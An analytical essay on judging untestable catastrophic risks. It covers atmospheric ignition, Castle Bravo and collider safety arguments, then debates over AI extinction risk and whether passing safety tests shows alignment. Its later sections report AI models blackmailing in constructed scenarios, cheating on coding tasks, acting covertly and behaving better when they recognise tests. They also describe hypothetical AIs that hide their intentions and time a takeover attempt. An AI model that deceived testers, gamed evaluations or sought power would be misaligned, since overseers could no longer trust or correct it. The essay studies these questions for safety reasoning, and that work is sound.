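The builders of the first atomic bomb had to use laboratory measurements of how nuclei react and observations of the stars to work out what a bomb would do to the air. They had no mentor to ask and no safe way to try the experiment they feared. Physicists have since judged the dangers of hydrogen bombs and particle colliders in much the same way, with mixed results.

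### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, but at a high enough temperature they collide hard enough to react and release energy. Some physicists feared that a nuclear bomb would set off these reactions in the air around it, and that the heat would set off more reactions in the air beyond, until they spread around the planet.

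Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first nuclear test, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had probably relied on similar reasoning before the test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it.

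The three physicists compared how fast nuclear reactions add energy to hot air with how fast the air loses energy as radiation. Electrons give off this radiation as they fly past nuclei, and most of it escapes because the air is transparent to it. The reactions can sustain themselves only if, at some temperature, they add energy faster than the air loses it. The physicists calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater.

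Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed in effect that every direct hit between two nuclei causes a reaction, which gives each nucleus a target area of about two barns (the barn is a unit for such tiny areas). In experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction releases a large amount of energy and that all of it heats the air.

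Even so, the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees losses exceeded gains by less than three to one. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a fireball large enough to be dangerous, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry away more of their energy.

The report ended by acknowledging that air might burn in some more complicated way than the one it had analysed. It called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

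The report did not estimate the probability of ignition, but an estimate became famous. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the analysis that would produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

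Later work strengthened the argument. Weapon designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction on purpose, even with the best fuel. In 1979 two physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, even if the water held 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

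The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to feed the explosion and had treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 also reacted in the intense blast of neutrons. They were experts in an exact science, and they knew that a mistake could be deadly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the case to distinguish a bad theory from a bad model. The designers understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model of this bomb left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of its energy.

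Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so anything they left out added to their error. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that the gains stayed below the losses, and they had already assumed far more nitrogen reactions than were likely. That allowance protected them better against a wrong number than against a way of burning that nobody had thought of, which is why the gap they listed first was the most important.

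### Strangelets and the first reassurances

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility, which he called "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his attempt to calm people seems to have started a new controversy.

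The new worry was a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* judged that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" such disasters.

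*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reason for dismissing black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances than physicists had assumed, and colliders might be able to make microscopic black holes.

The Brookhaven panel also used evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions similar to those in the machine, and the Moon has survived. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a related argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar and his colleagues put the chance that ten years of running RHIC would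 destroy the Earth below one in 50 million.

They admitted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to escape this argument. For example, strangelets might stop growing just before reaching the mass of the Earth, in which case every star could have a small strange core without anyone noticing. They considered such a coincidence very unlikely.

### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent objected to the claim that the astronomical evidence alone was reassuring enough. He did not say that the collider was dangerous, and he thought the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct.

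A chance of one in 50 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is the standard way to compare a small chance of a large loss with a smaller loss that is certain, though Alvaro De Rújula called it "absurd". The figure of 120 is an upper limit, because the evidence was also consistent with no risk.

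Kent also found elementary mistakes. Dar and colleagues had said their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the Earth would have about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed in that time. The Brookhaven panel had said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed its reassuring descriptions and said it relied mainly on theory. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the strength of the original version, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

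Kent looked for a better standard in British rules for nuclear waste, which rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk far below one in a million billion. That limit may be too strict because it ignores the benefits of research, as Kent partly conceded. But he was right that a laboratory should compare its risks with some standard before calling them small.

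### White dwarfs as natural trials

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva revived the fear of black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) began with the usual reply that cosmic rays already cause more energetic collisions on Earth than the LHC would, and found a gap in it.

When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus in the atmosphere, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Even if black holes made by cosmic rays might have passed harmlessly through the Earth for billions of years, one made at the LHC could stay and grow. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered what would happen if each reason for safety failed in turn.

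| Suppose that | Reason to think the Earth would survive |
|---|---|
| The LHC makes black holes | They should evaporate almost instantly |
| They do not evaporate, and they keep an electric charge | The Earth or the Sun would have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived |
| They do not evaporate, they lose their charge, and their unusually strong gravity reaches less than 20 nanometres | They would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage |
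| The same, but their strong gravity reaches more than 1.5 nanometres | Cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see |

White dwarfs are burnt-out stars, typically about as massive as the Sun but only about the size of the Earth. They are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole, which would then consume the star much faster than it could consume the Earth. Many white dwarfs have survived for more than a billion years, which is in effect a long natural experiment on this danger.

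The last two rows overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a moderate error in either limit would not leave a gap. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions, taking the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. A black hole's growth depends mainly on how it attracts matter from far outside it, where physicists have tested the laws well, so Giddings and Mangano did not need a theory of its interior.

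This argument is stronger than the first reassurances because it relies less on theory. Even if Hawking's theory of evaporation is wrong, the white dwarfs are still there, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has to explain how they survived. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a second check. According to Giddings and Mangano, this check would fail only if both cosmic rays consisted mostly of heavy nuclei, and high-energy neutrinos from space were either missing or unusually unlikely to make black holes.

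### The chance that the argument is wrong

However careful an argument is, it might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the calculation is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two separate ways, and we can add their probabilities:

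**P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers find it convincing but think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall chance of catastrophe, while the possibility that the report is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

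Almost all of this risk comes from the second term. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it by almost half. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify treating such a number as the actual chance of a disaster.

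To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of error:

- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction.
- In hospitals, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses were wrong, although the staff knew that mistakes could kill.
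- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

They concluded that one in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk Dar and colleagues calculated.

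These rates are a rough guide at best. Physicists checked the collider arguments much more thoroughly than most people check a medical paper, and many errors, such as a copying mistake in the third decimal place, make no difference to the conclusion.

The other number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is even harder to estimate. When Wilczek's reason for ruling out black holes failed, the danger did not become likely, because other reasons remained. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think somebody should have to argue for such a figure. A physicist might reply that evaporation, charge and the white dwarfs together provide that argument.

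An independent second argument can help a great deal. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and share no premises, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they share a premise that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 10,000, even if the arguments otherwise differ.

### Hume's doubts about reasoning

Hume had made a similar demand in the section of his *Treatise* on scepticism about reason. He observed that the rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. He concluded that we should trust any conclusion only as far as our record of reasoning justifies. Mathematicians, for example, become more confident in a proof each time they go over it, and more confident still when their colleagues accept it.

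Hume then argued that our estimate of our own reliability is also a judgement that could be mistaken, so we should correct it too, and then correct that correction. He thought each new doubt weakens the original belief until nothing is left, and that people keep their beliefs only because they are by nature unable to follow the reasoning to its end.

Ord and colleagues avoid this conclusion. They accept that their own argument might be wrong, and suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that we should take a safety report's figure at face value. Giving the reported one in a billion a weight of 90 per cent and one in a million a weight of 10 per cent produces an average of about one in ten million, still 100 times the reported figure. Hume seems to have wrongly assumed that every further doubt must push in the same direction. When we doubt a correction, it may turn out to be too large just as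 easily as too small.

### Discounting arguments for danger

The same formula lowers the estimate when someone argues that a disaster is almost certain. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent, and we would put it at 1 per cent if we learned the argument was worthless.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 48% |
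| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% |

A reader who thinks the argument is probably unsound should reject its conclusion that catastrophe is almost certain, but even a one-in-ten chance that the argument is sound leaves a risk that nobody would accept in an aircraft.

### Russell and world government

After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell argued that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. He concluded that anyone who wanted to avoid the first two had to support the third.

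The reasoning is valid if the list is complete, and there was a plausible case that it was. States had always fought wars, they now had nuclear weapons, and only a common government seemed able to stop them from fighting again. But the century ended without a nuclear war, and there were still many independent states, several with nuclear weapons.

Observation selection effects can't account for the prediction's failure either, because two of Russell's three outcomes would have left people alive to notice them. As at Castle Bravo, the mistake was leaving out a possibility. Russell left out the possibility that rival states would go on threatening each other for decades without using the weapons.

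The outcome refutes Russell's claim that there were only three possibilities, but it does not show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for 50 years. Russell had good grounds for calling the situation dangerous, but much weaker grounds for claiming that it had to end in one of three ways.

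### Cowen and Alexander

The economist Tyler Cowen objects to such arguments more generally. In a 2023 blog post, he wrote that he was distressed whenever he read about someone "arguing himself" into thinking that AI might destroy humanity. He thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw theirs. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a world that goes on working, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and thinks we should go ahead with AI.

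Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be reassuring. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing everyone, would not make the chance of that 1 per cent, because the items need not be equally likely.

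Alexander also considered whether Cowen might be relying on a base rate, since no major invention has yet killed everyone. He answered that people can get very different rates by choosing other *reference classes*, the sets of past cases used to calculate a frequency. Someone who prefers one class has to argue for it. Alexander himself estimated a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

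Cowen is right that if stories of disaster are easier to invent than stories of muddling through, people will produce many of them whether or not disaster is likely, so one more is weak evidence. That is a good reason to give an alarming argument a lower chance of being sound, but it cannot by itself justify a very low estimate of the risk. Suppose an argument would imply a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it were sound. To keep the overall risk below one in 1,000, Cowen would have to give the argument less than a one-in-500 chance of being sound. Such confidence fits badly with his claim that nobody can foresee these things.

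Alexander's position also has a weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, but the result depends on how the question is put, as with the list of things the aliens might want. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will leave everyone alive but poorer" cannot both start at 50 per cent if a third outcome is possible. Uncertainty therefore shows neither that a technology is dangerous nor that it is safe. Each side still has to say what it would believe if the other's argument failed, and why.

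### What makes an argument trustworthy

People who cannot run a trial can still ask whether an argument's conclusion would hold if part of the argument were wrong. The argument is easier to judge if its premises have already been tested in other circumstances. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on well-understood electrical forces and could compare their guess about nitrogen with measurements of similar reactions. Russell had no comparable evidence for his claim that rival nuclear powers could not coexist for long, because no rival nuclear powers had yet tried to coexist.

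Each step in an argument is a chance to go wrong, although a long argument is safer if its steps support the conclusion separately instead of each depending on the last. A wide margin protects against errors that nobody has found. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb underestimated its yield by a factor of about two and a half, which would not matter to an argument that needed only to be right within a factor of 1,000. But a margin is useful only if it covers the kind of mistake that people might make. For example, doubling the strength of every beam in a bridge does not protect it from a flood that washes away the ground beneath it.

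Independent checks are the best protection against an omission, especially when the people checking want to find one. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work over several rounds. They also suggest testing the method on smaller, more common accidents where it makes predictions about them. Kent wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before the experiment began, because Brookhaven's collider was almost ready to run by the time its panel was asked about strangelets.

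## What present AI systems show about more capable ones

Nobody has built an AI system that could overpower humanity, so people who fear one must rely on argument, as the builders of the atomic bomb did. Unlike those builders, they can also study weaker systems of the same general kind, which hundreds of millions of people use, mostly without harm. They disagree about how much they can infer from this record about more powerful systems.

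### The one-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns *alignment*, getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. An AI that pursues other goals is *misaligned*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

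The core of the book's argument has three premises:

1. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people. If something goes wrong at this stage, they can switch the system off and try again.
2. Their methods must still work once an AI, or a group of AIs, could overpower everyone. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them.
3. The two situations differ in ways that matter. A weak AI has no realistic chance of taking over, so its behaviour does not show what it would do with one.

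Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity will get only one try. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with space probes that nobody can repair after launch, but only when the engineers understand very well what they are building. They think nobody understands AI that well.

These premises show that a mistake would be fatal, but not that one is likely. To argue that one is likely, the book also claims that developers cannot predict what goals an AI will end up with. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and it would have been hard to foresee that this would produce a love of ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think training shapes an AI's goals just as indirectly.

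The third premise is the most disputed. In online notes to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing how a coworker called Bob would behave as a dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still throw him out, so his good conduct shows little about how he would behave with an army. Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to seize power, but they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the deception had worked.

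One critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions always differ from old ones, and most of the differences are harmless. But an American hairdryer may burn out in Australia, because the mains voltage there is about twice as high. Someone who understands electricity can predict which machines will fail. The dispute is partly about whether anyone understands AI well enough to predict which differences will matter.

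### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a long reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems rather than for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They consider a theory about training methods unfalsifiable in practice if it makes no testable predictions about any AI before the one that kills everyone.

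Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmailing people in constructed scenarios, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions. They say they would expect such behaviour if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices, and that most conversations with chatbots contain no such behaviour.

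A critic who signs as S.K. responded that some of the behaviour really is strange, such as one ChatGPT version's obsession with spirals. S.K. added that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, since humans have committed genocide. This second point seems right, because a developer who did not intend a model to cheat has failed to control its goals, whether or not a person might have cheated too.

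Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training an AI is more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Defenders of the book reply that fine control over the network does not help if many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, because developers can get exactly the behaviour they reward without knowing which goal produced it.

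### What Popper's criterion can decide

The charge of unfalsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun should bend starlight by a particular amount, so astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919. Popper thought that no observation could contradict the theories of the psychoanalysts of his day, because they could explain why a man would drown a child as easily as why a man would die trying to save one.

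Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of claim, and a claim that fails his test can still be true. "There is life somewhere outside the solar system" may well be true, although no search could cover enough places to refute it. He also accepted that speculation can become science later. Philosophers argued about atoms for more than two thousand years before anyone could test for them.

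The claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone is strictly falsifiable, since a superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. But the only direct test might be to build one and risk the disaster, as with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), argues that being easy to refute is only one of the virtues a belief can have. The claim that a coin from the street always lands heads is easy to refute, since a single toss has an even chance of disproving it. No single toss can refute the claim that the coin is fair, but that claim is more likely to be true because most coins are fair.

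Barnett and colleagues' stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares decide what their theory implies only after seeing the evidence, a habit Popper also objected to. The two men were writing about AI long before today's language models existed. The critics say the pair did not predict that such capable models would be so easy to make friendly, but have always said afterwards that their theory allowed for it.

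By Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky and Soares can use the six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence for the theory of alien drives only if they accept that well-behaved models would have counted against that theory. Suppose the chance of seeing the misbehaviour is 90 per cent if the theory is true and 45 per cent if a more optimistic theory is true. Seeing it then favours alien drives by 2 to 1, and not seeing it would have favoured the optimistic theory by 5.5 to 1.

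In the discussion of a review of the book, one commenter who also worries about advanced AI named two things that would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was models scoring close to zero failures on present safety tests. The second was people completely understanding how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works.

### Does gradual progress help?

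Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between a weak AI and an unstoppable one. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, when people could observe problems and correct them. They say this approach has already worked, because OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems it noticed.

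Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, does not think AI will be safe by default. But in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he expects that if developers fail at alignment, they will see harms that grow roughly exponentially, well before any that could kill everyone. Humanity would then have failed after many chances to get alignment right, not just one.

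A commenter on Barak's review argues that gradual progress does not remove the problem. People still eventually go from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, and the methods they developed before that point have to keep working after it. Barak answers that each step goes only from problems already solved to a slightly harder one. He doesn't believe a method would work one day and fail completely after a little more training.

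Another commenter gave an example of how small steps could still end in a surprise. In this example, an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance is 23 per cent. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. If they could make it overestimate its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18 per cent. They would probably stop it and could then study what happened, but they would have taken an 18 per cent risk of disaster to do so. If the AI were waiting for a 99 per cent chance, the same overestimate would expose it only when its real chance was 94 per cent.

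Barak objects that such stories assume an AI that cares about nothing except taking over. He thinks a misaligned model would also secretly pursue smaller goals, and that people would notice. He also expects there to be many copies of each model and several competing companies, so some AIs should act too early. If 1,000 copies each had a 1 per cent chance of giving themselves away, independently of the others, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of one model may all reason alike, in which case 1,000 copies would be little more likely than one to reveal the problem.

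Studying the AI systems that people catch may also teach them little about the ones they miss. Another commenter pointed out that if AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, researchers can study only those below it. Their findings would then have to hold for systems far above that level.

The history of the GPT models is evidence that methods can carry over from one generation to the next, but it is limited because there have been only four such steps from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Even if all four count as successes, Laplace's rule gives a five in six chance that the fifth will succeed. The rule treats every success rate as equally likely at the start, so someone with grounds for confidence beyond these four steps could put the chance higher.

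Fixing a problem can also make later tests harder to interpret. If developers retrain a misbehaving model until it passes a test, they may have removed the bad tendency or only taught the model not to display it in situations like the test. They should expect a good result on the same test in either case. Some critics fear a cycle in which companies fix each problem just well enough to keep selling the model, while the remaining problems become harder to find.

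### Hume and the empiricists

Some writers defend the empirical approach by applying Hume's view of causes to AI. They argue that whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe is a question of cause and effect, so nobody can settle it by reasoning alone. In his essay *Of Commerce*, Hume also warned against linking too long a chain of consequences when deciding what to do, because something is sure to upset the reasoning.

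These writers add that historians still argue about the causes of events for which they have full archives, such as the end of slavery, so people should be even less sure about the effects of a machine that does not exist yet. They want people to hold less extreme views and put more effort into experiments, but they do not conclude that AI is safe. The AI company Anthropic has similarly argued that it is hard to predict from theory alone how AI systems will fail, while warning that some problems might appear only in very advanced systems.

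Hume's argument applies equally to optimistic forecasts. The claim that a superintelligence trained like today's models would remain helpful is also about cause and effect, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Anyone who relies on present models to support this claim needs a reason to think a superintelligence would resemble them in the features that matter. Hume intended his rules for judging causes to help with such comparisons.

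Admitting that later evidence may raise a risk estimate also limits how low that estimate can be today, as one critic of the Humean argument pointed out. For example, a person can't consistently say that today's evidence puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.5 per cent and that there is more than a 10 per cent chance that later evidence will justify an estimate above 5 per cent. Their estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, and a 10 per cent chance of a 5 per cent estimate already adds 0.5 per cent to that average.

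Yudkowsky's essay makes a more general point with a story about a fraudulent investor called Bernie Bankman. Every customer who has withdrawn their money from Bankman has received 144 per cent of what they put in two years earlier. His spokesperson says that future customers will get the same, and that anyone who doubts it is preferring theory to observation. Yudkowsky replies that honesty and fraud are both theories about Bankman's motives and accounts, which nobody has observed. A fraudster who wants more deposits would also repay early customers, so the payments hardly distinguish between the two theories.

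The essay attributes the spokesperson's reasoning to people who argue that future AIs will be safe because present ones are. One reviewer looked for anyone who had made so crude an argument in 2024 and found nobody. Barnett and colleagues come closer than most, since they treat the fact that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone as evidence against the theory. But they also give a reason to expect good behaviour to continue, based on their account of how training works.

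### Why safety is hard to measure

Good behaviour can fail to predict safety for several different reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, described four in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022):

- The cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests for years while doping. An AI that passes safety tests may likewise be safe, or may be good at hiding what it does.
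- King Lear's elder daughters flattered him while he had power and turned on him once he had given it away. An AI that behaves well while people control it may behave differently when they no longer do.
- Researchers who have only mice to study cannot learn much about abilities that mice lack. Present AIs may be too limited to show the behaviour that people are worried about.
- An AI with abilities far beyond any human's could be as hard to prepare for as a first meeting with aliens.

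Only the Armstrong case involves a system that is deceiving its testers now. Lear's daughters might have meant what they said at the time. So evidence that present models are sincere would reduce the worry about present deception but do little to reduce the others.

### Twenty clean tests

Bayes' rule can show how much a set of successful tests should reassure us. To illustrate, we can apply it to three hypotheses about a model that passes 20 independent safety tests, using invented pass rates.

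| Hypothesis | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 99% | 82% |
| Openly misaligned | 60% | 0.004% |
| Misaligned, but recognises tests | 98% | 67% |

The odds that the model is openly misaligned rather than well aligned fall by a factor of about 22,000. The odds that it is misaligned but recognises tests, rather than well aligned, fall by only about 18%.

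Two people with different priors should therefore change their minds as follows.

| Hypothesis | Optimist before | Optimist after | Pessimist before | Pessimist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 90% | 95.7% | 50% | 71% |
| Openly misaligned | 5% | Almost 0 | 25% | Almost 0 |
| Misaligned, but recognises tests | 5% | 4.3% | 25% | 29% |

Both people rightly become more confident that the model is aligned. But the pessimist should also become more confident that it is misaligned and recognises tests, because ruling out open misalignment raises the probability of both other hypotheses.

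More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. A tenfold reduction in the odds that a model is misaligned and recognises tests would take about 227 clean results, even assuming that such a model fails 2 per cent of tests and an aligned one fails 1 per cent. If both failed at the same rate, no number of tests would help. A deceptive model might even pass more often than an aligned one because it put more effort into passing. If it passed 99.5 per cent of tests, 20 clean results would slightly raise the odds of deception.

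The tests are probably not independent either, since a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others like it.

A test that the model cannot recognise is far more useful than one it can. If the misaligned model passes such a test only 60 per cent of the time, as an openly misaligned one does, a single clean result gives as much evidence as about 49 clean results from tests it can recognise. Ten clean results from unrecognisable tests would cut the odds of deception by a factor of about 150.

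The calculation leaves out an AI that has no plan to deceive anyone now but would act differently if it had power. Such a model would pass present tests as often as an aligned one, whether or not it recognised them as tests, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of which kind of model it is. To tell them apart, testers would have to convincingly simulate a situation in which the model has power, or find a way to understand its goals before it acts on them.

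### The coworker's cookies

When clean tests change the odds so little, the conclusion depends on how likely hidden misalignment was to begin with. Barnett and colleagues point out that, without specific evidence of a plot, nobody seriously suspects a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They think we should treat the idea that friendly AIs are secretly hostile in the same way.

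The conclusion about the coworker is correct, but the cookies don't support it, because a poisoner would bring cookies too. We eat them because our prior probability of being poisoned is tiny. That prior comes from long experience of human beings. We know that very few people poison their colleagues, and we know roughly what coworkers want and what would happen to a poisoner.

Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with seizing power. The way developers make an AI friendly also weakens the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies train a model over and over until it says it is friendly, so the claim is little evidence of what goes on inside it. A closer comparison might be a job applicant who has been coached by an agency for months to seem generous. We would still expect most such applicants to be harmless, but only because they are human.

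Bankman's customers should be more suspicious than the coworkers, because other frauds have worked by repaying early investors and it is very hard to earn 20 per cent honestly every year. The two analogies lead to opposite conclusions because they start from different priors, and neither shows which prior suits AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares base a prior on the claim that most of the goals that could lead an AI to act friendly would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them. But counting possible goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to have a bad one. Most conceivable reasons for bringing cookies to work may be sinister too, yet few people who bring cookies have those reasons. The probability depends on which goals training tends to produce.

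People can look for cases in which present models developed goals that nobody intended. They can also check whether models can tell when someone is testing them and, if so, whether this changes their behaviour.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

S.K. wrote that the most advanced models probably know when someone is testing them. Researchers had already measured this. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately hides or misrepresents something relevant to its task. They then trained models to recall and apply rules against such behaviour before acting.

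The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent, across a wide range of situations not included in that training. This supports the view that developers can reduce misbehaviour by finding and correcting it.

But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that the more aware models were of being tested, the less often they acted covertly. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

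Later that month Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of this suspicion, misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. Such experiments are promising because they come closer to the unrecognised test in the calculation above.

These results are evidence that a model could do well on tests partly because it recognises them. They are much weaker evidence that any model has a lasting hidden aim, because a model without one might also behave better when it recognises a test. Barak, one of the researchers on the OpenAI study, takes the covert behaviour as a sign that people can observe such tendencies early and work on them. His critics can reply that the study detected only behaviour that was still visible.

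### What a serious failure would show

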